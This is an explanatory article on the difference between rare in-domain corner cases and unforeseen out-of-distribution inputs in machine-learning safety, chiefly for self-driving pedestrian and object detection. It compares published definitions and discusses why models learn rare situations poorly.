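# Corner cases and unexpected cases: rare in-domain inputs and out-of-distribution inputs in machine learning safety

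## Rare inputs, new inputs and what a model learns from

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that finds people in photographs, developers collect photographs, mark the people in them, and run an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the marks. The finished model can be very accurate on scenes like those in the collection. It makes more mistakes on scenes that are rare in the collection, and nobody can guarantee its accuracy on things the collection does not contain.

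A *corner case* is a rare or extreme input, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that falls within the situations the system is meant to handle and that its developers can describe in advance. The word "corner" comes from engineering. If each operating condition is an axis, a corner is a point where several conditions reach their extremes together, as when a loudspeaker distorts only at full volume, with full bass, in humid air. An *unexpected case* is an input of a kind that the training data did not represent and the developers did not anticipate, involving a variable they had not listed among the operating conditions.

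Suppose a company trains software to draw boxes around pedestrians, cars, bicycles and other usual occupants of a street in images from a car's camera, using footage from a single city. One night, in heavy rain, a man steps out from behind a parked van that hides him from the waist down. This is a corner case because the developers know about night, rain and parked vans, but few of their images combine all three. On another day, a light aircraft makes an emergency landing across two lanes. This is an unexpected case because no one thought to label aircraft, so the detector has no correct label to give it.

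### How the detector learns

The usual method is supervised learning, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on using such software where failures can kill, sets out in its opening chapter. A person draws a box around each object in each training image and gives the box a class, for example "pedestrian". The detector is a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes the image and outputs boxes and classes of its own. A *loss function* then turns the errors (a missed person, a wrong class, a misplaced box) into a single number, and the algorithm changes the parameters so as to bring that number down. With f for the detector, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its labels, ℓ for the loss and n for the number of images, training looks for the f that makes this average small:

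(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average covers the images the company has. Those images are a sample from the *training distribution*, the pattern of which scenes and labels occur and how often. For the one-city detector, it includes that city's crossings, buses and street lighting, in the proportions the camera cars recorded. An input is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, if it has almost no probability under this distribution.

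A model that classifies every training image correctly can still get the next image wrong. Statistical theory gives bounds on the expected error, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. The main one, as the National Academies note, is that all the data come from a single, unchanging distribution, but on a road the distribution is always changing.

### What a held-out test set can show

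Developers normally set aside some of their images before training and test the detector on them afterwards. The detector's score on this *held-out test set* shows whether it has just memorised its training images, and is a fair estimate of how well it will do on new images of the same kind.

The overall error rate gives little information about corner cases because it weights each situation's error rate by that situation's share of the test images. If half-hidden pedestrians on rainy nights make up one test image in a thousand, failing on every one of them adds only a tenth of a percentage point to a detector's error rate. The test set gives no information about how the detector handles unexpected cases such as aircraft, because no test image contains one.

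Even a carefully designed dataset can leave out difficult conditions and rare objects. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used collection of street images from 50 cities, mostly German. Earlier datasets each covered a single city, either Cambridge, Heidelberg or Karlsruhe. The Cityscapes team divided 5,000 finely labelled images into 2,975 for training, 500 for tuning and 1,525 for testing. They kept all the images from each city in the same group and balanced the groups by city size, region and time of year. But they filmed only from spring to autumn, and they left out heavy rain and snow because they believed such weather needs its own techniques and datasets. They also dropped the rarest object classes from the benchmark, which left 19 of 30. These decisions were reasonable and openly stated, but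 they mean that a high Cityscapes score does not measure how well a model handles heavy rain, snow or the excluded objects.

Even small differences in light affected the results. Cordts and colleagues trained a network to check how they had divided their data, and it scored 3.8 percentage points better on images from the end of the year than on the full test set. They attributed this to softer light under autumn cloud. Training for cool, cloudy days or for warm, sunny ones raised the score on matching images but not on the balanced set.

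Models face a harder test when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector on each of four image collections and tested each one on all four. The detectors often did well on their own collection and much worse on another, especially when one covered only driving and the other covered varied everyday scenes. Correcting for differences in object names between collections recovered only some of the loss. The researchers also showed pairs of images to 78 people, who judged correctly 84 percent of the time whether both came from the same collection. Images in a collection evidently share a recognizable look, so a held-out test set resembles the training images.

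### The domain and the data collected from it

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and places, in which a system's makers intend it to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. An ODD rarely covers exactly the same conditions as the dataset, which contains what the cameras recorded, although people often talk as if the two matched.

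Suppose the company declares that its detector will work throughout the city, day and night, in any weather, but its camera cars collected data only during office hours in a dry summer. Rain at night is then inside the ODD from launch but missing from the data. The National Academies call this *data-to-real distribution shift*, in which performance drops when the system enters a part of its domain that the training data covered poorly. Developers may not know where those parts are. Many projects reuse data collected for another purpose, and coverage is hard to define for images because every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel.

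Night is the clearest example of a condition that is common on the road but scarce in the datasets. Takken and You (2026) report in *NightSteps* that developers have largely used favourable daytime footage to train models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross, and that little is known about how well these models work in the dark. They assembled dashcam footage from six cities so that researchers can test this. EuroCity Persons, a collection of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities, includes night scenes, but far fewer labelled ones than day scenes.

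George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, used EuroCity Persons to measure how that scarcity affects detection. They computed the miss rate of Pedestron, a pedestrian detector trained on the daytime images. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over several settings that allow more or fewer false alarms. It was 14 percent by day and 20 percent by night. For pedestrians partly hidden by other objects, a situation similar to the man behind the van but without the rain, it rose from 24 percent by day to 31 percent by night.

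Rain on top of darkness makes matters much worse. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CD-FKD*, trained a standard detector on clear daytime images alone and scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found seven classes of road user, people among them:

| Test condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 54.9 |
| Clear night | 36.6 |
| Fog by day | 32.1 |
| Rain at dusk | 27.9 |
| Rain at night | 12.1 |

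Their own training method, which shows the detector blurred, shrunken and otherwise damaged copies of the daytime images, raised the clear-day score to 62.7 and the rainy-night score to 23.4. The rainy-night score nearly doubled but was still well under half the clear-day score. Every element of a rainy night is familiar to any driver, and developers could have identified the combination at the start of the project and collected examples of it.

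The aircraft, however, may come to rest on a city road at noon, in dry weather, while the car is driving below the speed limit and every stated condition of the ODD is satisfied. The National Academies call such settings *open worlds*, in which a system will meet novel objects even inside its domain. Checking that the car is within its ODD therefore does not catch unexpected cases. A promise to collect data from every part of the ODD does not catch them either, because nobody knows to look for these objects.

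### Changes in appearance and changes in content

Researchers use two further terms for departures from the training distribution. One is *covariate shift*, a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same. For example, a woman on a zebra crossing may be clearly visible in sunshine but only a grey outline in thick fog, and the correct label is "pedestrian" both times. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes ACDC, a dataset built on this idea, which has about 1,000 images each of fog, rain, snow and night from Switzerland, labelled with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

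*Semantic shift* is a change in what is present. An example is the same crossing in sunshine, with the same camera and image quality, but with an aircraft standing where the bus usually stops. The list of labels has no entry for aircraft. Both shifts can produce OOD inputs. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), modern models often give wrong predictions with high confidence on such inputs, so checking for low confidence is not a reliable way to flag them.

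The National Academies illustrate distribution shift with two rows of stop sign photographs, captioned "real environments" and "harsh environments". They say a system trained on the top row would have difficulty with the bottom row because its conditions are more extreme. The point is sound, but the caption misdescribes the pictures. They come from the dataset in *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017). The top row shows signs filmed on Belgian streets, and the bottom row shows signs rendered in a video-game engine. Both rows include largely the same harsh conditions, among them rain, snow, darkness, blur and a dirty lens, which the researchers added with visual-effects software. The figure still illustrates covariate shift, because every sign remains a stop sign while the images change in two ways, from clean to degraded and from filmed to simulated.

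Temel and colleagues trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 clean images of real signs and tested them on twelve types of degradation at five strengths. Severe blur or overexposure cut accuracy by at least 27 percent for every method. Video compression errors, which shift parts of the picture out of place, cut it by at least 30 percent even at the mildest strength. Darkening lowered it by a few percent at most, because the software evened out the brightness of each image before classifying it. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much the degradation harms a model's accuracy. These 2017 classifiers were weak by present standards, but *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a much more diverse collection of signs, still warns that high benchmark accuracy need not carry over to real roads and that many types of sign are scarce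 in the data.

Corner cases tend to involve covariate shift and unexpected cases semantic shift, though the match is not exact. Definitions also differ. For example, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) bases its definition on the training distribution rather than on lists of difficult scenes.

### The claim to be tested

Engineers typically address corner cases with *targeted data*, training examples that developers collect, select or generate to cover one named weakness. For unexpected cases, they design the system to detect that an input is unfamiliar and respond safely, for instance by slowing down and leaving more room.

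When George and colleagues trained their daytime detector further on 4,000 real night images, its miss rate at night fell from 20 percent to 14 percent, the same as in daytime. Developers can't do this for an object nobody has thought of. The National Academies observe that collecting novel inputs is paradoxical, since a developer who had them would usually train on them, and they would stop being novel. For open worlds, they therefore advise detecting novelty and acting cautiously at once, then gathering data on the new thing and retraining.

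It can be hard to tell whether a real accident involved a rare input or a new one. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the vehicle's software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Any developer could have listed a person pushing a bicycle in the dark as a corner case, but the software could not settle on a classification when it encountered one. The car needed a safe way to respond to that uncertainty as much as better training data.

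A team that mistakes an unexpected case for a corner case adds aircraft to the training data, but the car still has no safe response to other inputs the team did not anticipate. If the team instead treats a corner case as an unexpected one, it relies on an alarm and leaves the detector weak on rainy nights. The car then either keeps braking all evening or, when the alarm fails, drives towards a pedestrian it has not detected.

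## Where the line between corner cases and unexpected cases falls

A team choosing between more training data and a safe response needs to know which kind of input it has, but published definitions differ. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) set out to build a system that flags corner cases in video. They called the task ill-defined because the field had no accepted definition of a corner case. ARCADE (2021), a European project on automated driving, held a workshop on "edge cases", the looser industry term, and found that a DIN and SAE specification and a United Nations working group also had different definitions of that term.

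Workshop participants noted that some engineers deduce possible edge cases from a comprehensive analysis of the system, while others regard new edge cases as unforeseeable by definition and look for them by monitoring vehicles. The distinction between corner cases and unexpected cases resembles this split. It is a working distinction with no standard source, and it combines the questions of whether developers could have described the input in advance and whether the training data represented it.

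A system's training data usually covers the same inputs as its intended domain, but not always. If a company trains only on Cityscapes, which leaves out heavy snow, and sells cars in Munich, heavy snow is a corner case for which it has no training examples. Most published definitions use only the training data or only the intended domain as the criterion, or use model failure instead, which is why they classify the same inputs differently.

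### Conditions that developers can list

*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters. Its example combines an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these, and only the combination might be rare. The paper reserves "edge case" for a rare situation that needs specific design attention before a system can handle it safely. If a car can handle the example above without special design work, the situation is a corner case but not an edge case. If the combination causes a new problem that rarely arises, it is both. Some edge cases are not rare combinations, such as a unique road sign, an unexpected animal on a highway, or a light haze that a person would find unremarkable but that makes the car's perception fail.

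*Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, defines an edge case as one rare but plausible parameter value and a corner case as a combination of such values. By these definitions, an icy road alone is an edge case, and an icy road with a blinding sun is a corner case. Neither term covers an object that no parameter describes.

Engineers can produce such lists automatically. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Zwicky box, a grid in which each row lists the possible values of one relevant feature of the operational design domain, such as weather, lighting or road type. A program can generate every combination by taking one value from each row. It can produce a situation with night, rain and a parked van without anyone having to imagine them together, but it can't produce one with the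 aircraft, because no row contains it.

As a rough test, then, an input is a corner case if developers can build it from entries they already have, and an unexpected case if they would need to add a row. The test fails for cases that depend on the order of events, such as a pedestrian who vanishes behind a turning car and reappears. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a Zwicky box cannot express such cases. A driving instructor could still describe that pedestrian, so "can describe in advance" has to mean more than "can generate from the grid". They also note that many corner cases, in their broad sense of the term, are by definition missing from a description of the design domain.

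### Catalogues of difficult scenes

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, call corner cases "unexpected and unknown" situations. They sort them with a scheme from their 2020 paper, ordered by how hard each level should be to detect in theory:

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image | Dead pixels, glare from the setting sun |
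| Domain | The general surroundings | Heavy snow, a dark and rainy street, driving on the left in Britain |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree, a demonstration, a rush-hour traffic jam |
| Scenario | Events over a stretch of video | Overtaking a cyclist, a person stepping out from behind a trailer |

The examples do not fit the definition well. Breitenstein and colleagues label overtaking a cyclist "known", and some drivers face a setting sun every clear evening. They also wrote the examples so that a team could go out and film them, and a team can describe in advance anything it can film on instruction. By the working distinction, every entry is therefore a corner case, including the bear. The list is useful for planning a recording campaign but cannot help with cases that nobody thought to include.

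Breitenstein and colleagues say they follow Bolte and colleagues, who define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. Bolte and colleagues propose a system that predicts the next video frame, subtracts it from the real one, and looks for large errors on road users near the car's path. Their example of something unpredictable but harmless is an aircraft that appears in the sky. The same aircraft would matter on the road, but their list has only eight relevant classes, from person to bicycle, and they acknowledge that the network will assign even an unknown object to one of its known classes. The system would therefore count an aircraft on the road as relevant only if it misclassified the aircraft as something like a truck or a bus.

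Schmidt and colleagues object to defining corner cases by example. Their example is the traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a "collective anomaly", meaning familiar objects in unusual numbers. But BMW and Daimler have Level 3 systems, which drive the car under set conditions while a person stands ready to take over, and these operate only in traffic jams, so jams are normal for them. Schmidt and colleagues argue that such lists reflect what people find difficult and don't account for what the training data contain. This is a good objection, though a jam might well be an anomaly for a network trained only on empty country roads.

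Other researchers consider the training data but confuse it with the design domain. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases, uses "corner case" for both rare situations and unknown objects. It also equates "outside the operating parameters" with "not part of the training data".

### Failures and gaps in the data

A different approach is to look at what the model does. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, reports that some researchers define corner cases as rare combinations of input values. It adopts another definition, under which a corner case is any input that makes the AI function behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) writes a version of this as a set:

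{ x : DL(x + δ) ≠ label(x) }, with 0 < |δ| ≤ ε

Here x is an input, DL is the deep-learning model, and δ is a small change to the input, no larger than a fixed limit ε. The set contains inputs that the model already gets wrong and inputs so close to the border between two classes that a slight change to them changes the model's answer.

A tester can apply these definitions, but only after running the detector on the input, and the result doesn't show why the detector failed. A pedestrian in bright sunshine is a corner case if the detector misses her. The half-hidden man in the rain is not a corner case if the detector finds him and small changes to the image make no difference. The aircraft is always a corner case because the detector has no label for it. A team with a set of such failures still has to work out which of them more data would fix.

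By 2026, Koopman no longer relied on the 2019 contrast. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* proposes calling anything under-represented in, or missing from, the training data an edge case, whether or not people consider it rare. Heavy parkas are common, but if a company collects its data in summer, a person in a parka is an edge case for its cars. Koopman proposes this definition because, when a robotaxi makes a mistake on video, its defenders tend to say the situation was rare and critics reply that it happens to them every week, but neither remark has any bearing on whether the car had enough training examples.

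Some mistakes by an automated vehicle come from missing sensor data rather than too little training, so Koopman goes too far in saying that, equipment defects aside, any mistake is by definition an edge case, something the vehicle was under-trained on. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, separate *rare* objects from *hard* ones. The model makes errors on rare objects because the training set has few like them, and more examples reduce the error. Hard objects are those the sensors record too little of, such as a vehicle so far away or so well hidden that the laser scanner returns only a handful of points. Adding more such vehicles to the training data doesn't help, because the scans still lack the information the model needs. The man behind the van is partly rare and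 partly hard. More pictures of half-hidden people on rainy nights should help the detector find him once his upper body is in view, but not while he is still wholly behind the van.

### Definitions by probability

Two recent definitions use mathematics in place of examples. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, classify the samples in a dataset that are difficult to learn from. One category is simply wrong labels. The other two concern the inputs, and they depend on the *support* of a distribution, which is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce at all. With P for the distribution behind the main body of data, and in simplified notation:

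- *atypical*: x is inside the support of P, but P(x) is very small
- *OOD*: x is outside the support of P, so P(x) = 0

Seedat and colleagues distinguish atypical samples from OOD samples because practitioners should handle them differently. An atypical sample might be a familiar object from an odd viewpoint. OOD samples vary in degree. A pixelated copy of a handwritten digit is "near" the original data, while a photograph of a dog among the digits is "far" because it comes from a different process. OOD samples are likely errors, to detect and perhaps remove from the dataset, whereas atypical samples are valid and the practitioner may need to collect more of them. The advice about OOD samples does not carry over to driving, because a car has to respond to whatever is in front of it. The advice about atypical samples matches the usual advice for corner cases.

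The edge of the distribution's support is hard to find. Dogs are easy to separate from digits because people writing digits don't produce images of dogs. But the same camera, on the same car, could film both buses and an aircraft on a city street during an ordinary shift. The aircraft scene is very unlikely but possible, so the definition, read literally, makes the aircraft atypical and puts it in the same category as the man in the rain.

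No finite dataset can settle where the line falls. Koopman illustrates this with Powerball, an American lottery whose grand prize has odds of 1 in 292,201,338. Someone who studies a million tickets has about one chance in 292 of seeing a grand prize, and will most likely conclude that there isn't one. The equivalent on the road is a dry surface that oil or sand has made slippery. It is part of the world the data were supposed to represent, but if it didn't occur while the cameras were running, nothing in the data distinguishes it from something that cannot happen.

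Schmidt and colleagues avoid the question of what is possible by using only what the company has recorded. Let D be the set of training images with their labels, and P_D the distribution of that set. A new image x with correct label y is a corner case if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

They divide corner cases into two main kinds, which follow the division between semantic and covariate shift:

- *semantic*: P_D(y) ≈ 0, usually because of something in one region of the image
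- *covariate*: P_D(x) ≈ 0 while P_D(y) > 0, with the whole image affected

Their term "corner case" therefore covers much of what the working distinction calls unexpected, including the aircraft. The formula makes the traffic jam easy to classify, since one only has to check whether the training set contains jams.

Its weak point is the sign "≈". A training set is a finite list of images, so taken literally it gives probability zero to every image not on the list, including a new photograph of an ordinary crossing. A useful result requires a density estimate, a method that spreads some probability to images near each recorded one. One estimate that Schmidt and colleagues use passes each image through the network and measures the distance between the resulting internal numbers and those of the 50th-nearest training image. A different network would produce different numbers and could rank the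 same images differently. Someone must then choose how low the density has to be for an image to count as a corner case.

The results on foggy images show why that choice matters. Their method missed most images with the lightest fog, which they explain by saying that the density there is not close to zero, so the images hardly count as corner cases. They may be right, and they add that light fog barely reduced the network's accuracy. But the density can only be known through the estimate, and if any miss can be explained by saying that the image was not a corner case, the definition cannot be used to check the detector.

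They also leave out the example most people would think of, a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car. They consider this a risky but known scenario, and the remedy is to drive slowly past parked cars. They call such situations *observability* corner cases because the single image does not contain the necessary information, and they leave sequences over time to future work.

### Borderline inputs

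Koopman illustrates distance from the data by plotting training examples as points in two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Point A falls in the gap between them and might be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. Because the model has no training data there, it may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet. Point B falls far from both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, where the model has nothing to extrapolate from.

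Neither point fits the idea of a corner very well. A damp road is in the middle of the range, where a tester looking for extremes would not go. But any developer could name it, so it is a corner case in the working sense. So is B, because every driver's handbook covers ice and floods, even though they are far from this dataset. How far an input is from the data is separate from whether developers could foresee it, and a map of the data shows only the distance. For a frozen road, the team needs both remedies. It needs data, which it can gather because it knows what to collect, and a cautious response until the data arrive.

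New combinations of familiar things are harder to classify as corner cases or unexpected cases. Koopman describes two scenes containing a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. In the second, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set would include every object in the second scene, but the correct behaviour is quite different from that in the first.

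Whether this scene is a corner case under Schmidt and colleagues' formula depends on what the model has to output. If the labels are names of objects, nothing is new and the scene is not a corner case. If the label is the correct action, the image looks much like the many that were paired with "stop, then go", and "stay stopped" is a familiar action from red lights, so only the pairing is new. P_D(x, y) is then close to zero although P_D(x) and P_D(y) are both ordinary, and the scene meets the general definition of a corner case without belonging to either of its two kinds.

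Koopman gives many more examples, including a stop sign folded back against the side of a school bus and a student with a stop-sign decal on a backpack. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) adds a pedestrian who is standing still while travelling at 20 miles an hour, as someone on an electric scooter would be. A developer could have described any of these cases beforehand, but may not have, since there are far too many to write down. The working distinction is least precise here, because "can describe in advance" depends partly on how hard a team has tried. A careless team will meet more unexpected cases than a thorough one on the same streets.

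Conversely, the cameras sometimes record something that no one would have thought to list. Jiang and colleagues used a density estimate to rank the vehicles in Waymo's public dataset by rarity. Those near the rare end included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. They describe rare members of a known class as, in one sense, "in-category, out-of-distribution examples". Seedat and colleagues would have to call them atypical, since they are valid vehicles from the same source as all the others. Jiang and colleagues' phrase makes sense only if "out-of-distribution" means "of very low density", which is how many engineers use it. The ranking also turned up a few boxes that annotators had drawn or labelled wrongly, so a team cannot tell from low density alone whether it has found a strange vehicle, which it should train on, or an annotation error, which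 it should correct.

### Four inputs under six definitions

The table applies the definitions to the one-city detector, assuming a training set with a few rainy nights, many traffic jams, stop signs only on fixed poles, and no aircraft.

| Definition | Half-hidden man on a rainy night | Aircraft on the road | Rush-hour jam | Stop sign held by a road worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman, Kane and Black | Corner case | Edge case | Neither | Corner case and edge case |
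| Breitenstein and colleagues | Anomalous scenario with domain shift | Single-point anomaly | Collective anomaly | Contextual anomaly |
| Koopman | Edge case | Edge case | Not an edge case | Edge case |
| Seedat and colleagues | Atypical | Atypical or OOD, depending on where the support ends | Ordinary | Atypical |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Covariate corner case, depending on the threshold | Semantic corner case | Not a corner case | Depends on what the model outputs |
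| Working distinction | Corner case | Unexpected case | Neither | Corner case if the team could have listed it |

The definitions suit different uses. Developers planning next year's data collection can list the cases they are able to describe and then film them. Software in a moving car has no access to what its developers had thought of, but it can compute an input's distance from the training data and compare it with a threshold. A definition by density, despite its faults, is therefore the only one in the table that a car could apply by itself to an object nobody has named.

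### How an input changes category

Each of these labels depends on the system's training data and its designers' expectations as well as on the input. Snow is far outside Cityscapes but routine for a network also trained on ACDC's snow images. Koopman, Kane and Black mention an icy road in a tropical climate, a combination that designers may have dismissed as impossible. They add that the cases a team finds or overlooks also depend on the region, the season and which odd scenes turned up in the training data by chance.

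The label also changes with time. After an aircraft lands on a road, the developers know that this can happen, can describe it, and can ask for pictures of it. The landing has changed from an unexpected case to a corner case, although the detector handles it no better than before. Bogdoll and colleagues give a milder example, a photograph that they use to illustrate unknown objects. They describe it in machine-readable form, roughly as a costumed pedestrian who is next to the road, not moving, and facing the camera. Once someone has written that description, the object is no longer unknown, and a company can film more people in costume.

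Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, data stop being corner cases once they enter the training set. Koopman, Kane and Black say something similar about edge cases, but they require a team to handle the case as well as identify it. Their rule is safer, because under Schmidt and colleagues' definition a case can lose its label while the car still gets it wrong. Training on one photograph of a white aircraft at noon may do little to help the car recognise a grey one at dusk, and Koopman warns that training on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it.

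When an alarm goes off, it is not obvious which sort of case caused it. Bolte and colleagues distinguish a *novelty*, which is anything unlike the data seen so far, from an *anomaly*, which departs from normal behaviour. If the training data represented normality well enough, every novelty would be an anomaly. But with real datasets, many novelties are ordinary things the cameras happened to miss, so a person has to look at the image and decide whether it shows an anomaly, such as an aircraft, or something ordinary, such as a parka.

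Fixing such cases one at a time may not make the car much safer. Koopman, Kane and Black observe that if the supply of rare defects is practically infinite, removing even many of them changes little, because the next failure will probably come from a defect nobody has seen yet.

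## Why models learn rare situations poorly

Rare situations have as little effect on the training loss as on a test set's overall error rate. If each mistake adds a loss of 1 and a model always fails on a situation that makes up a share p of the data, those failures add only p to the average loss, so training does little to correct them. For example, suppose a driving system errs on 1 percent of all inputs, including every instance of a situation that occurs once in a million inputs. Correcting every error in that situation would lower the average loss by 0.000001. Reducing the overall error rate from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would lower it by 0.0001, a hundred times as much, even if all of the improvement came on clear roads at noon.

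In *Driving The Long Tail*, an essay from the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing traffic. Cars encounter this so rarely that a system that fails every time may still have an acceptable average time between failures. But any car running the software will make the same mistake in a similar scene.

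According to the National Academies, statistical learning trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. This matters when the frequencies change. For instance, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans, because cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

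An alternative to the average is the *worst-case loss*, maxᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is the loss on whichever training example the model handles worst.

A model that fits every training example perfectly minimises both the average loss and the worst-case loss. But training usually stops short of a perfect fit, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) point out in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that the approximate solutions can be very different. If each mistake has a loss of 1, a model with an average loss of 0.001 may be wrong on one training example in a thousand, and those examples may all be of the same kind. A worst-case loss below 1 means that the model makes no mistakes on the training set.

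They tested this on face detection, where a watermelon is a rare negative example that is hard to classify because it is oval and can seem to have eyes. Their algorithm draws half of its training examples at random and the other half according to weights, and an example's weight rises each time the model gets it wrong. They compared this with ordinary training on about 274,000 small images, a tenth of which they held out for testing. After 14,000 passes through the data, the network trained the ordinary way still misclassified 0.13 percent of the training images and 0.35 percent of the test images. The new algorithm reached zero training errors after about 30 passes, with a test error of 0.14 percent.

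Ordinary training slowed down because it spent nearly all its time on images the network already classified correctly. When the network still misclassifies one image in 769, only about one in twelve random batches of 64 contains such an image. The new algorithm was designed to put about 32 useful images in every batch.

The experiment's setup favoured the worst-case approach because Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler first removed every image that an ordinarily trained network of the same design got wrong. This guaranteed that a perfect fit existed and probably removed many labelling errors. On messier data, a single wrong label can dominate the worst-case loss. They propose ways to tolerate such outliers, but these require the outliers to be fewer than the useful rare examples. They also report the test error over all images, not over the rare ones alone.

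Their theory suggests that a model may need only a few rare examples. Typical images teach the network what eyes, noses and mouths look like, which already eliminates most of the wrong rules. A few watermelons may then be enough to choose among the remaining rules, provided the training algorithm fits those watermelons.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Each appearance of a rare input still moves the model's parameters in the right direction, so a low weight in the average doesn't by itself prevent the model from learning it. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that random movements caused by common inputs can outweigh this effect.

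They construct an artificial dataset in which nine examples out of ten are of one common type. This type has two equally correct answers, and the label records one of them at random, much as a recording of a human driver shows only one of several safe choices. The remaining tenth consists of many different rare inputs, each with a single correct label. The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example at a time and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on it. The argument then has four steps:

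1. *Signal.* Over T training steps, a rare input of probability p appears about pT times. Its label is always the same, so each appearance moves the relevant parameter in the same direction, and the total movement grows as pT.
2. *Noise.* The common input appears at almost every step. Even if the network already gives each answer a probability of one half, which is correct, the label shows only one answer and moves the parameters towards it. These movements average zero, but like the steps of a random walk they don't cancel exactly, and their sum grows as √T.
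3. *Dimension.* Only part of each random movement affects the parameter that matters for the rare input. In a space of d dimensions that part is about 1/√d, so the accumulated noise is about √(T/d).
4. *Threshold.* To learn the rare input reliably, the signal must be at least about as large as the noise:

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td) ≳ 1, and therefore T ≳ 1/(d p²)

With d = 1,000, the formula gives:

| Probability of the input, p | Training steps needed, T | Appearances in that time, pT |
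|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10³ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁵ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

The input in the third row is 100 times rarer than the one in the second and needs 10,000 times more training. Its appearances are 100 times further apart on average, and it needs 100 times as many of them to outweigh the noise that builds up in the meantime. The top row shows a limit that the essay does not discuss. At p = 1/d a single appearance is enough, so the noise matters only for inputs rarer than that.

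Real data contain many rare inputs, some much rarer than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a *Zipf distribution*, in which the i-th most common input has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. Suppose the model has learned every input more common than the i-th and fails on all the rest. Its error ε is the total probability of the rest:

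ε ≈ i^(−(β−1)), so i ≈ ε^(−1/(β−1)) and pᵢ ≈ i^(−β) ≈ ε^(β/(β−1))

Putting this pᵢ into the threshold gives the amount of training needed for a given error, and solving for ε gives the rate of improvement:

T ≈ 1/(d · ε^(2β/(β−1))), so for fixed d, ε ≈ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

For β = 2, the error falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much training. For β = 1.25, it falls as T^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

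The long tail causes much of this slowness even without noise. If a model could learn each input after seeing it once, T would be about 1/p and the exponents would double, to 1/2 and 0.2. Halving the error would then take 4 times as much training for β = 2 and 32 times as much for β = 1.25.

### Weaknesses in the argument

*Driving The Long Tail* overstates this result by calling it rigorously proved. The argument is an estimate of the size of two effects in a network with one hidden layer, the layer of units between input and output. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the hidden units that handle rare inputs are switched off for common inputs, so common inputs don't update them. The noise can therefore build up as the formula assumes only while those units still respond to common inputs, and the essay doesn't estimate how long that lasts. The essay conjectures that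 deeper networks would do worse but offers no measurements.

The random labels also limit where the argument applies. It concerns *end-to-end* driving, in which one network turns camera images into a driving path by imitating people, who make different choices in the same situation. The argument explains less of the one-city detector's weakness on rainy nights, because a clearly visible bus has one correct label, so common images produce much less of this noise.

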